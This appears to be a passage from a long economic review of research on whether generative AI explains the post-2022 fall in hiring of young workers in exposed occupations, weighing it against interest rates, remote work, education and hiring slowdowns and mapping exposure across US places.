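The figures so far group people by occupation or industry, whether or not their employer uses AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tried to identify the employers that do. They used the LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms, and almost 200 million job advertisements. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. To find these advertisements, they searched for keywords and then used a language model to discard those that mentioned AI without offering such a job. By March 2025, 10,433 firms qualified, fewer than 4% of the total but with about 16% of the jobs.

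In this study, "junior" refers to a position's rank, as classified by the data company Revelio Labs, not a person's age. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that later adopted AI and firms that did not. It began falling at the adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters for years and continued on that trend. Junior employment in highly exposed occupations fell about 7% relative to junior employment in less exposed ones. Graduates of mid-ranking universities fared worse than graduates of the most or least prestigious ones.

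Slower hiring again explains most of the decline. Firms that adopted AI hired far fewer juniors. The rate at which juniors left also fell, but by less. Slightly more juniors were promoted, but too few to explain much of the decline.

The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, which is early for a new technology to have replaced many people. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers were acting on what they expected AI to do. Hiring people and dismissing them later is costly, so a firm that expects to need fewer analysts in two years has a reason to stop recruiting now. The researchers could not test this directly. If it is right, some young people missed out on jobs because of employers' expectations, and junior hiring could recover at firms that expected too much of AI.

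Using job advertisements to detect AI adoption misses firms whose staff use chatbots without a formal project, which probably makes the estimated effect too small. It also picks out large firms with ambitious technology plans, which may differ from other employers in ways that affect junior hiring. Research on adoption is mixed. Meng and Chen cite evidence that adoption of Copilot, an AI assistant, is associated with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Firms that adopt it may be expanding for other reasons, but the link shows that AI use and junior hiring can rise together.

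### Graduates who never enter

Household surveys follow people in and out of work, so they can show what happened to people no firm hired, which payroll records cannot. In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in January 2026, Atkinson and Yamco used the Current Population Survey to find out at what point 20-to-24-year-olds were losing out on employment. They divided occupations into thirds by AI exposure and, because each group contained few survey respondents, averaged the figures over 12 months.

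The share of this age group employed in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Young people in these occupations were no more likely than before to lose a job and become unemployed, and those already unemployed found work at much the same rate as other groups. The weakness was in moves straight from outside the workforce into a job, as students make when they leave college. Atkinson and Yamco found that the share of entrants who got work within their first month of looking had fallen by more than three percentage points since late 2023 for the most exposed jobs, but had held steady for the least exposed.

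This supports the payroll study's account of fewer openings, but it doesn't show what happened to the entrants who weren't hired. They do not seem to have added to graduate unemployment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed.

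Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, score each college major by averaging the AI exposure of the occupations its recent graduates entered before late 2022. This is the shift-share method used for places, applied to a major's mix of jobs instead of a city's. Because the score depends on the degree, a computer science graduate who ends up selling phones still counts as exposed, whereas a payroll study would count that person as a retail worker. The researchers link these scores to records of employment, earnings, time to a first job and job changes after graduation.

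The study also separates majors that lead to a narrow set of exposed occupations from majors that offer alternatives. For example, an accounting graduate may have fewer other options than an economics graduate, even if the two majors have the same average exposure. The June 2026 summary describes the design but gives no estimates.

### Why textbook knowledge might go first

If AI is behind the decline, there must be a reason why a 23-year-old programmer is at risk while a 45-year-old colleague is not. The payroll researchers' most direct evidence concerns how people use AI in each occupation. They used Anthropic's classification to separate uses of Claude that automate work from uses that assist workers, then estimated how each type relates to employment growth, holding the other type and total use constant.

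Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment grew about 10 percentage points less in jobs with one standard deviation more use of AI to automate tasks. Use of AI to assist workers had no significant link with employment growth in this age group. The gap associated with automation shrank steadily with age, to less than 4 points for workers in their late twenties and less than 1 point for those over 40. For workers over 40, employment grew 1.5 to 2.4 points faster in jobs where AI was used more to assist. Newer data from Anthropic gave similar results for automation.

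Interest rates and the pandemic don't easily explain this age pattern. But occupations where people delegate a lot to Claude may also differ from others in ways that affect young workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose an explanation based on two kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as accounting rules, statistics or the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as knowing when a client is hiding a problem or which of two correct answers a manager will accept. Language models learn from text, so they are better at reproducing codified knowledge. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge, while their older colleagues have both.

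In another Dallas Fed article, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis points out that the same task can play a different part in two people's jobs. Drafting a standard contract may be the most skilled thing a new lawyer does and the least skilled thing a partner does. If AI takes over the drafting, firms lose their main reason to hire the new lawyer, while the partner gains time for work that clients value more.

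Davis tested the idea on 205 occupations, using the pay gap between experienced and entry-level workers as a sign of how much experience matters. The median gap, or experience premium, is 40%, but it is below 10% for fast-food cooks and above 100% for lawyers and credit analysts. In occupations with the median premium, wage growth after 2022 was almost the same whether AI exposure was high or low. In occupations with no premium, wages grew 0.28 percentage points more slowly for each standard deviation of additional exposure. In those with premiums near the top of the range, they grew 0.2 points faster. These differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small and could partly reflect a drop in the number of junior workers included in the average wage.

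For a more direct test, the payroll researchers had a language model score each of ADP's 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 for how much codified, or textbook, knowledge the job needs and how much tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and older people's grew faster in those with high tacit scores. The result for older workers holds after controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation, but the result for young workers does not, because jobs that need codified knowledge mostly require a degree. The researchers therefore cannot tell from these data whether young workers' employment grew more slowly because AI replaces codified knowledge or because something else has gone wrong in the market for graduates.

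In experiments, AI tools usually raise the output of inexperienced workers the most, which ought to make juniors more attractive to employers. Hosseini and Lichtinger offer a model of how junior hiring could fall anyway. In it, AI takes over some junior tasks completely and makes juniors faster at the rest, so a firm with a fixed amount of work needs fewer of them. Juniors gain only if working faster lets them take over work that seniors used to do.

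The researchers looked for each effect in job advertisements. At firms that had adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in junior postings after 2023, but the researchers found no measurable movement of senior tasks into those postings. A junior who does a task twice as well may still be out of a job if the firm doesn't need more of that task done.

### How large the effect is against total employment

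In November 2022, about 57% of the workers aged 22 to 25 in the payroll sample were in the two most exposed groups of occupations, so the 11% fall in their employment there reduced the age group's total employment by about 6 percentage points. Growth in less exposed jobs added back about 4 points, leaving the total down 1.9%. The age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, and employment across all ages grew about 6% over the same period. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment across all ages grew about 4%.

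Employment growth has been weaker more recently, but young workers have fared much worse. Nela Richardson of ADP Research reports that employment in highly exposed occupations fell 0.2% in the year to June 2026, while it rose 0.6% in the least exposed. Fortune (2026) reports that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell 3.8% in the year to April.

The 19% shortfall amounts to 21 missing workers for every 100 young people who held exposed jobs in November 2022. Those young people were less than 6% of the sample, so a rough upper limit on jobs lost is 1.2% of the sample's November 2022 workforce.

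Even that is probably too high, because the measure counts some people twice. A graduate who takes a warehouse job after failing to find work as an analyst lowers the exposed group by one and raises the comparison group by one. If each group starts with 1,000 young workers and 50 people make this switch, the exposed group ends up nearly 10% smaller than the comparison group (950 against 1,050). Total employment has not changed, although the 50 people may well be worse off.

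Atkinson and Yamco reach a much smaller figure because they count only the fall in the share of young people with exposed jobs, without comparing it to growth elsewhere. They estimate that if each of those lost jobs had left one more person unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points between November 2022 and September 2025.

The payroll figure may also be too large for the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked it against the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the payroll sample but by only 2 in the survey, which is not statistically different from zero. Part of the difference comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

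The two sources differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young employment growing faster in exposed jobs than in less exposed ones. In professional, information and financial services they show similar gaps, 23 points in the payroll sample and 21 in the survey. The loss of entry-level jobs is therefore better established in the industries that knowledge-heavy cities depend on than in the economy as a whole.

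## How much of the fall in young hiring AI explains

Occupations that score high on AI exposure are mostly office jobs. Many employ mainly graduates, and people can do much of the work from home. Anything else that hurt office jobs after 2021 can therefore look like an effect of AI. But to account for the payroll study's 19% shortfall without AI, another cause would have to hit exposed jobs harder than other jobs, and young workers harder than older ones. It would also have to explain why the gap was still widening in mid-2026.

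Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations for the fall in young hiring by comparing occupations that are alike in some respect other than AI exposure. Using firms present in ADP's records since January 2018, they measured how far employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI lagged growth in the least exposed fifth.

| Occupations alike in | Gap, November 2022 to June 2026 (percentage points) | Margin of error (95%) |
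|---|---|---|
| Nothing else (no controls) | 17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8 |
| Whether people can do the work from home | 17.3 | ±8 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | 15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | ±10 |
| Interest rates, remote-work ads and degrees together | 8.0 | ±11 |

The remaining gap of 8 points in the last row of the table is not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the true gap is zero. As a rule of thumb, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 times its standard error (a measure of how much the estimate varies by chance). The standard error in that row is 5.7 points, so a study with these data would often miss a true gap of less than 16 points. The same rule helps in judging studies that found no effect of AI.

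### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the rate rises set off a hiring slump that researchers mistook for an effect of AI. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI products. In 238 million US job ads, they found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. They also doubt that employers could have replaced staff with AI so quickly. Nearly half of the payroll study's decline for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for large businesses. At the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of large firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

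The interest-rate explanation requires jobs exposed to AI to be unusually sensitive to borrowing costs. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, against less than 2% in the least exposed fifth, and Iscenko and Curto Millet regard these industries as the ones that suffer most when credit tightens. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used other economists' estimates of how employment in each occupation had responded to past rate changes, and found that exposed occupations are less sensitive on average, since rate rises hit jobs such as construction hard. But the estimates predate 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may miss the effect on software firms that had relied on cheap funding.

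Tucker estimated how each industry responds to unexpected changes in monetary policy and found that AI-exposed industries were not especially sensitive. Rate shocks up to 2023 could explain at most a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment by mid-2025, and they could not explain the sudden drop in hires after ChatGPT's release. If that share applies to the 12% fall Tucker found in the most exposed industries, interest rates account for at most 3 points of it. The remaining 9 or more points could be due to AI or other causes.

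Frank and colleagues reached a different result in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, which uses unemployment insurance claims. Claims in exposed occupations rose relative to other occupations as interest rates rose. Without adjusting for this, their model showed a large and highly significant effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's release. With the adjustment, the effect almost disappeared. However, rates rose steeply only once in these years, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other changes over the same months.

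In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the payroll researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find that the decline in jobs for exposed young workers becomes significant only in 2024 when they compare jobs within the same firm. They now think other factors explain at least part of the earlier fall. Interest rates are a weaker explanation for the later decline, because the gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall.

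### The pandemic hiring surge and its reversal

In the payroll data, employment of young people in exposed jobs, relative to those in the least exposed jobs, rose about 13 percentage points from its 2018–19 level to a peak in mid-2020. It was back at roughly that level by November 2022 and has since dropped about 17 points below it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the early-pandemic boom were simply unwinding, the fall would have stopped at the 2018–19 level.

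It could have gone further if firms had hired too many people of all ages in 2021 and then reduced their staff by recruiting few juniors for several years. But employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in exposed jobs kept growing, so firms don't seem to have been trying to cut staff.

The end of a hiring bubble at technology firms appears to explain little of the gap for young workers in the payroll data. Removing computer occupations leaves the gap essentially unchanged, and removing technology firms shrinks it only slightly. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* puts the share of young graduates who work in high-tech industries at 10.3%, so a slump confined to those industries would miss most of them. Ads for software developers did fall sharply after peaking in early 2022. A tax change that took effect that year also made developers more expensive, because firms had to spread the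 deduction for their salaries over five years. Frank and colleagues mention this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested properly.

### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that researchers have blamed AI for a fall in young hiring that owes more to remote work. New recruits learn from the people around them and are harder to train and supervise from a distance, so firms that keep remote work may prefer to hire people who already know the job. When Lambert and Schindler ranked 683 occupations by AI exposure and by the share of job ads offering remote work, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77. A study that measures only AI exposure will therefore also pick up much of the effect of remote work.

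One study examined the share of new hires who went into junior positions, using records of 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn résumés, and 407 million job ads from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When each factor was considered alone, one standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in that share from 2023 onward, and one standard deviation more remote work with a fall of 1.69 points. When both were included in the same regression, the fall associated with remote work was still 1.42 points, but the fall associated with AI exposure dropped to 0.41. In Britain, AI exposure was still significantly associated with junior hiring in one comparison.

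Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that had advertised any remote jobs in 2021–22 later reduced the junior share of their hires and ads by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more than other firms with similar exposure to remote work and AI. They had no equivalent measure of which firms had adopted AI. Their AI score only estimates what language models could do, so the comparison favors remote work. They simulated random errors in the AI score and found that these would rarely make an effect of AI look like one of remote work. The simulation doesn't cover systematic errors, which exposure ratings can also have.

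The clearest evidence on why remote work might hurt beginners comes from a single Fortune 500 company. Emanuel and two co-authors (2026) report in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, a New York Fed post, that workers who sat near their teammates got more feedback, and that younger workers lost the most when they were apart. The firm hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. After they reopened, it resumed hiring them, except on teams spread across locations. Higher interest rates or better AI should have affected both kinds of team, so they don't easily explain the difference.

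Emanuel and her co-authors also estimate that remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. They compared jobs that people can do remotely with other jobs. In remote-friendly jobs, young graduates' unemployment rate rose by almost one percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24, while in other jobs the gap between young and older graduates soon returned to normal. They then allowed for the large share of young graduates in remote-friendly jobs. Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, so 64% of the rise is roughly 0.4 percentage points. This rough estimate may include the effects of other things that hurt remote-friendly jobs, although the age difference persisted when the researchers held AI exposure constant.

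In the payroll data, by contrast, remote work explains little of the gap. Exposed jobs also fared worse among occupations that people cannot do from home, such as bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young hires. They suspect that the difference comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler define a junior by position, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age. LinkedIn also probably covers tellers and clerks, the workers who would best help distinguish the two explanations, less well than analysts.

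Remote work and AI may also work together. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an essay in the newsletter Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate tasks that a machine can read. If so, controlling for remote work also removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

### Education and the supply of graduates

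Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree roughly halves the payroll gap, from 17.9 to 9.1 percentage points. In the larger group of firms present since 2021, the gap falls from 19.3 points to 5.9. Much of the apparent effect of AI could therefore come from something that hurt graduates in general, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic.

But controlling for the share of graduates may remove an effect that AI really had. Suppose AI replaces knowledge people learn at college, and an occupation loses 2% of its young jobs for every 10 percentage points of its workforce with a degree. Occupations with the same share of graduates would then lose the same percentage of their young jobs, so researchers who compared only those occupations would find no effect of AI, although it had caused every loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with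 and without the control as a range.

That range is hard to narrow because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young employment fell overall but differed little by AI exposure. This counts somewhat against the AI explanation, even though exposure varies less among these jobs. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed. Problems with college education cannot directly explain this split, which extended to workers up to age 30.

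A larger supply of graduates would raise unemployment among them, but on its own it should not reduce the number of young people in exposed jobs, which fell 11%. However, Tucker lists rising education levels among workers in exposed occupations as a possible factor. For example, if more people take a master's degree first and start work at 24 instead of 22, fewer 22-to-24-year-olds have jobs even if employers recruit as many people as before.

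The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* series also reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not driving it. A rise in both groups suggests a shared cause, but some of the rise among people without degrees could also come from graduates taking jobs that would have gone to them.

### A general freeze in hiring

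Hiring has been slow throughout the economy. Employers hired the equivalent of 3.2% of their workforce in April 2026, down from 3.5% in March, according to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment*. A hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group first, because older groups keep gaining people who age into them. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that this could produce the age pattern in the payroll data even without AI.

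A hiring freeze that was equally severe everywhere could also widen the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs. Many people start less exposed jobs at 18, so even during a freeze, workers turning 22 would replenish the young group. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, and most people enter them at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this point but find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18-to-21-year-olds, where the effect should be much smaller. They conclude that firms have cut hiring of young people in exposed jobs by more than a general freeze would imply.

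Ageing also makes the continued widening of the gap weaker evidence against the rival explanations. A lasting cut in recruitment takes about four years to have its full effect on employment in a four-year age group. A single permanent drop in hiring in 2022 or 2023, for instance after a move to remote work, would therefore have widened the gap steadily up to 2026 without any further cause.

### Earlier breaks, or none

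If AI caused the decline, exposed jobs should have started to fall behind after the tools became available. New York Fed researchers looked for that pattern in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), using Anthropic's observed-exposure scores. Ads for exposed occupations began to decline relative to other ads before 2022, showed no clear further break after ChatGPT's release, and stopped losing ground after 2023. Within exposed occupations, ads for junior and senior positions moved roughly in parallel. The researchers conclude that AI may be contributing to the slowdown but is not its main driver.

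They show confidence bands in their charts but don't state the smallest effect they could have detected. Ads are also an imperfect record of hiring. An employer can advertise a junior post and fill it with someone experienced, and AI may encourage employers to post jobs they are less serious about filling. Lambert and Schindler used ads from the same supplier but found that the share asking for three years' experience or less fell more in exposed occupations. Part of the disagreement may come from how each team defines a junior job.

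Frank and colleagues found a similarly early turning point in unemployment insurance claims. For each state and month from January 2015 to October 2025, they divided the number of claimants from each occupation by the number of people working in it. In the most exposed occupations, this rate began to rise in early 2022 and leveled off at about its pre-pandemic level after ChatGPT's release.

However, a hiring cut would hardly show up in unemployment claims. The data cover only 22 broad occupation groups, and graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim. Even layoffs of young people would be hard to see. If workers under 26 file a tenth of an occupation's claims and their claims rise by 20%, the total rises by only 2%, while the difference between more and less exposed occupations is typically between 20% and 80%. The payroll study also found no rise in departures, so we would expect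 flat claims from both studies' findings.

Frank and colleagues therefore also followed graduates through 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Even before ChatGPT's release, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes at the same stage to start in the most exposed jobs. They were also underrepresented in highly paid jobs, which suggests a broader problem. But after the release, the extra pay for a more exposed first job shrank by about 70%, as one would expect if AI had reduced demand for that work. The salaries are a data company's estimates, not recorded pay.

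### What happened after earlier recessions

Young workers in exposed industries have fallen behind before. Meng and Chen measured employment changes in the same 21 states over two recessions and their aftermaths, and over the recent period.

| | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | Recent, to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, most exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
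| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, most exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative loss of young workers in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The last row compares the exposed industries with the others for each age group, then compares the two age groups. The result is similar in all three cases, though language models could not have caused the first two. The recent case is unusual because it happened without a recession. In 30 periods outside the 2008–09 recession, this relative change almost always lay between −8% and +9%.

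The data are too noisy to show that the episodes are alike. Given the standard errors, a test could reliably tell two of them apart only if they differed by roughly as much as the whole recent loss. In the household survey, Meng and Chen had an 80% chance of detecting a relative fall of about 11% between November 2022 and June 2025. They estimated a fall of about 2% for that period, so the real fall could be several times as large.

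They also shuffled the exposure labels among industries to see how often chance would produce such a large gap. A gap that large almost never appeared when they shuffled labels across all industries, but it appeared about 12% of the time when they shuffled only within broad sectors. It is therefore hard to tell whether the problem lies in AI-exposed industries or in whole sectors such as information or finance.

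### Graduates in summer 2026 and workplaces in Denmark

Fairlie and Wu studied unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 because AI may by then have been common enough in workplaces to affect them. They compared that summer with earlier ones because recent graduates' unemployment is normally almost two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year. They found no significant increase, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. They found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations with more remote work.

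Three months of survey data on a small group cannot rule out a moderate effect. Meng and Chen compared unemployment by age and exposure over 14 months of the same survey, and with a standard error of 0.7 points, they could reliably detect only changes of about two points or more. Fairlie and Wu's comparison is simpler but uses fewer people, so they could easily have missed a one-point rise.

In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied actual use of AI by linking surveys on chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. Iscenko and Curto Millet summarize the effects on earnings and hours as "precise zeros", and report that workplaces that adopted AI neither created nor eliminated more jobs than others. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell in Denmark too, but the decline was unrelated to AI adoption. Frank and colleagues report that a second round of Danish data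 also showed no measurable effect on earnings, with chatbot use nearly universal at workplaces that support it.

A precise zero rules out all but small effects. The precise estimates here cover the pay and hours of people who have jobs, so they provide little evidence about graduates whom nobody hired. The workplace comparison covers hiring, but it would miss a decline that also affected workplaces without AI, for instance if managers everywhere hired less because of what they expected AI to do.

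### Why unemployment, employment and hiring can disagree

A large cut in hiring can have little effect on the unemployment rate. Suppose 1,000 graduates normally leave college each year, of whom 600 take exposed jobs, 340 take other jobs and 60 are unemployed. Employers then cut hiring for exposed jobs by 15%, or 90 people. Of those 90 graduates, 50 find other jobs, 25 go back to college and 15 keep looking for work.

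In the first year, hiring in exposed jobs falls by 15%. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in those jobs falls by only about 4%, because three of the four graduating classes are unaffected. Employment in other jobs rises, so the gap between exposed and other jobs is about 7%. The new class's unemployment rate rises from 6% to 7.7%, which might well not show up in a household survey.

Meng and Chen compared household survey averages for January to October 2022 with those for July 2025 to September 2026. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell about 12% relative to their employment in other occupations, after subtracting the equivalent change for older workers. The same calculation for unemployment rates showed a change of only 0.1 percentage points.

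Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, according to the New York Fed (2026). That rate covers graduates in every occupation, so it can also rise for reasons unrelated to exposed jobs.

### Common ground, and what would settle the dispute

These researchers find no sign that AI has caused widespread job losses, and most accept that young people in exposed jobs have had a harder time since 2022. Even Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured what AI caused. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large effects of AI on work, and Frank and colleagues do not claim to know which of the other forces was decisive.

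No study yet supports a single figure for AI's share of the fall in young hiring. Interest rates explain up to a quarter of the decline Tucker measures, controlling for education removes half of the payroll gap, and accounting for remote work removes about 70% of AI's apparent effect in Lambert and Schindler's data. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap and measure different outcomes, so AI's share can't be found by subtracting them from the total. AI is a poor explanation for the drop in 2022 and early 2023, when few firms had the tools. It is a more plausible cause of the losses since 2024, which are largest for young workers in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks.

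Better estimates would need data on which firms use AI and when they started. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot add this to their records because ADP hides its clients' identities. The ideal dataset would cover every employer each month and record workers' ages and occupations, remote-work policies, and whether firms replaced people who left. Researchers would still have to account for firms choosing whether to adopt AI, since those that do may already be planning to hire differently.

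Some evidence will come from data already being collected. If remote work is the main cause, companies that bring their staff back to the office should start hiring beginners again, as the firm in Emanuel's study did. If employers made one lasting cut in 2022 or 2023, the gap should stop widening by about 2027. If it keeps widening after that, employers must have cut hiring again, which would fit with AI having a larger effect as the tools improve.

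## Which places hold the exposed jobs and how they have fared since 2022

Cities differ in how much office work they do, which gives another way to test whether AI is behind the fall in hiring of young workers. If AI is the main cause, cities with many exposed jobs should have lost more entry-level work since 2022 than cities with few. Researchers have several good maps of exposed jobs, but only patchy data on what has happened to entry-level work in each place.

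### Where the exposed jobs are

The Brookings Institution's *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* averages OpenAI's exposure ratings for 738 occupations over the jobs people hold in each county and metropolitan area. San Jose scored 43%, and San Francisco, Durham, New York and Washington also scored high. Las Vegas scored 31%, and Toledo and Fort Wayne also scored low. Brookings presents these figures as the share of workers who could see generative AI change at least half of their tasks. But its method note describes an average of occupation scores, which is a different quantity, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

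Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, used job ads instead of jobs. Its researchers rated almost 2,900 workplace skills by how much generative AI could change how people perform them, and scored each sector by the share of its skills that AI could change substantially. They then gave each of 386 metros the average sector score of the ads employers posted there in the 12 months to May 2026. San Jose again came first, at 59, followed by Seattle (57), Washington (54), San Francisco (53) and Austin (52). Homosassa Springs, Florida, and Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, had the lowest scores, at about 40. Many ads there are for factory, health care and shop work.

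Measuring a city's exposure from job ads makes it harder to tell whether AI has cut hiring, because a cut in hiring also changes the exposure score. Suppose 30% of a city's ads are for software jobs, which score 70, and the rest score 40. The city's score is 49. If software firms then post a third fewer ads, software falls to 22% of the total and the city's score drops to about 47. The city looks less exposed because its exposed employers are hiring less. The Brookings map, which uses employment, has less of this problem because employment changes more slowly than advertising.

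Brookings has since drawn a third map from Anthropic's scores, which are based on what people do with Claude. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) found that in the 100 most exposed counties, 14% to 19% of workers are in occupations where people already use AI mostly to automate tasks. These counties include New York County, San Francisco, Santa Clara County (which contains San Jose), Boulder and Hennepin County (which contains Minneapolis). The three scales measure different things, so San Jose's 43% and 59 cannot be compared. But the maps largely agree on which kinds of places are most exposed, and the Tufts index also puts San Jose first.

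They also agree that most places differ little, with only a few technology centers far above the rest. Huntsville, Alabama, ranks tenth on Indeed's list with about 49, so the other 376 metros all fall between about 40 and 49. The average is 44. Brookings found an average of 35% in the 821 most urban counties and 30% in 1,053 rural ones. Every city needs nurses, cooks, drivers and office clerks, and these common jobs dominate the averages.

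Exposure can vary more within a state than between well-known cities. In California, Brookings' county scores range from 26.7% in rural, mountainous Mono County to 42.8% in Santa Clara County, a wider gap than the one between San Jose and Las Vegas. State averages don't show this variation. In Muro and colleagues' data, Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota score between 10% and 11%, and the most exposed states between 13% and 17%. A study that compares states therefore has little variation in exposure to analyze.

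### How the map changed

Before generative AI, researchers expected automation to hit different places from those now most exposed. In 2019 Brookings forecast the largest effects in small and rural communities where fewer people had degrees and many worked in factories, food service, transport, farming, shops or mining. In 2020 it mapped exposure to AI by comparing the text of AI patents with job descriptions. San Jose, Seattle and Salt Lake City scored high, but so did Detroit, Louisville, Greenville in South Carolina and the farming and logistics center of Bakersfield, because many AI patents at the time overlapped with factory work.

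Nevada's exposure ranking depends heavily on which technology is assessed. The 2019 report placed the state among the most exposed because so many of its people work in hotels and restaurants. The 2020 map placed it among the least exposed, and in 2026 Muro and colleagues ranked it last. Its mix of jobs had not changed enough to explain the drop. The researchers had changed their assumptions about which tasks machines would take over, and they could change them again if AI became better at physical work.

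### Job ads in Texas, Minnesota and New York

Indeed Hiring Lab reports that job postings are somewhat lower in highly exposed metros, without giving a figure. Dodini and Smith's *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, published by the Dallas Fed, compares Texas job ads for more- and less-exposed occupations within the same industry. For each additional 10 percentage points of an occupation's tasks that AI can automate, according to Anthropic's data, ads had fallen about 5% more by the end of 2023 and about 8% more by early 2025.

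Ten points is a large difference on this scale, because only about 5% of a medical records technician's tasks count as automatable and the average in the data is about 4%. Dodini and Smith therefore estimate a much smaller effect on all Texas online job ads, a reduction of 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. To get these totals, they also assume that AI left ads for unexposed jobs unchanged.

Dodini and Smith also followed firms that advertised jobs throughout the period. The more exposed firms had cut their ads by 8% to 9% by early 2026, about the same as the estimated decline for occupations. So the decline does not come mainly from old firms closing or from new firms that use AI and need fewer people.

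The Dallas researchers' estimates for the whole United States were similar, so the result reflects exposed occupations rather than anything particular to Texas. Using similar data, the New York Fed researchers found that the decline began before ChatGPT's release and did not speed up afterward. The Dallas comparison removes the effect of industry-wide slumps, but its estimate would still include any decline already under way within industries.

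University of Minnesota Duluth's *You've got your degree–now what?* tracks Minnesota job ads that ask for no more than three years' experience. In 2020, nearly 60% of them were for the third of occupation groups most exposed to AI. By March 2026 the share was 44.7%, down 7.6 percentage points since November 2022, so about half of the drop since 2020 came before ChatGPT's release. The share could also fall without any drop in the number of ads for exposed jobs, because growth in health care hiring would lower it. But that growth would not explain why, in all eight of the exposed occupation groups, entry-level jobs lost share after November 2022 while jobs asking for at least six years' experience gained it.

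New York City's figures, from the Center for an Urban Future, a nonprofit research group, show the steepest declines. Entry-level openings there fell 37%, or almost 30,000, from 2022 to 2024 (Bloomberg, *For young New York job hunters, entry-level roles are vanishing*). Paid internships fell from nearly 11,000 in 2019 to just under 7,000 in 2024. A later report from the group found that entry-level ads for computer and mathematical jobs had fallen 49% since 2022 (Wilkins 2026, *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows*). Ads in office support, finance and design also fell sharply.

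These are raw counts, without a comparison city or an adjustment for the national slowdown, and they start in 2022, when ads for exposed jobs peaked. Wilkins also mentions that technology firms were reversing their pandemic hiring. The decline in internships is measured from 2019, which avoids the 2022 peak but may include a lasting effect of the pandemic on offices.

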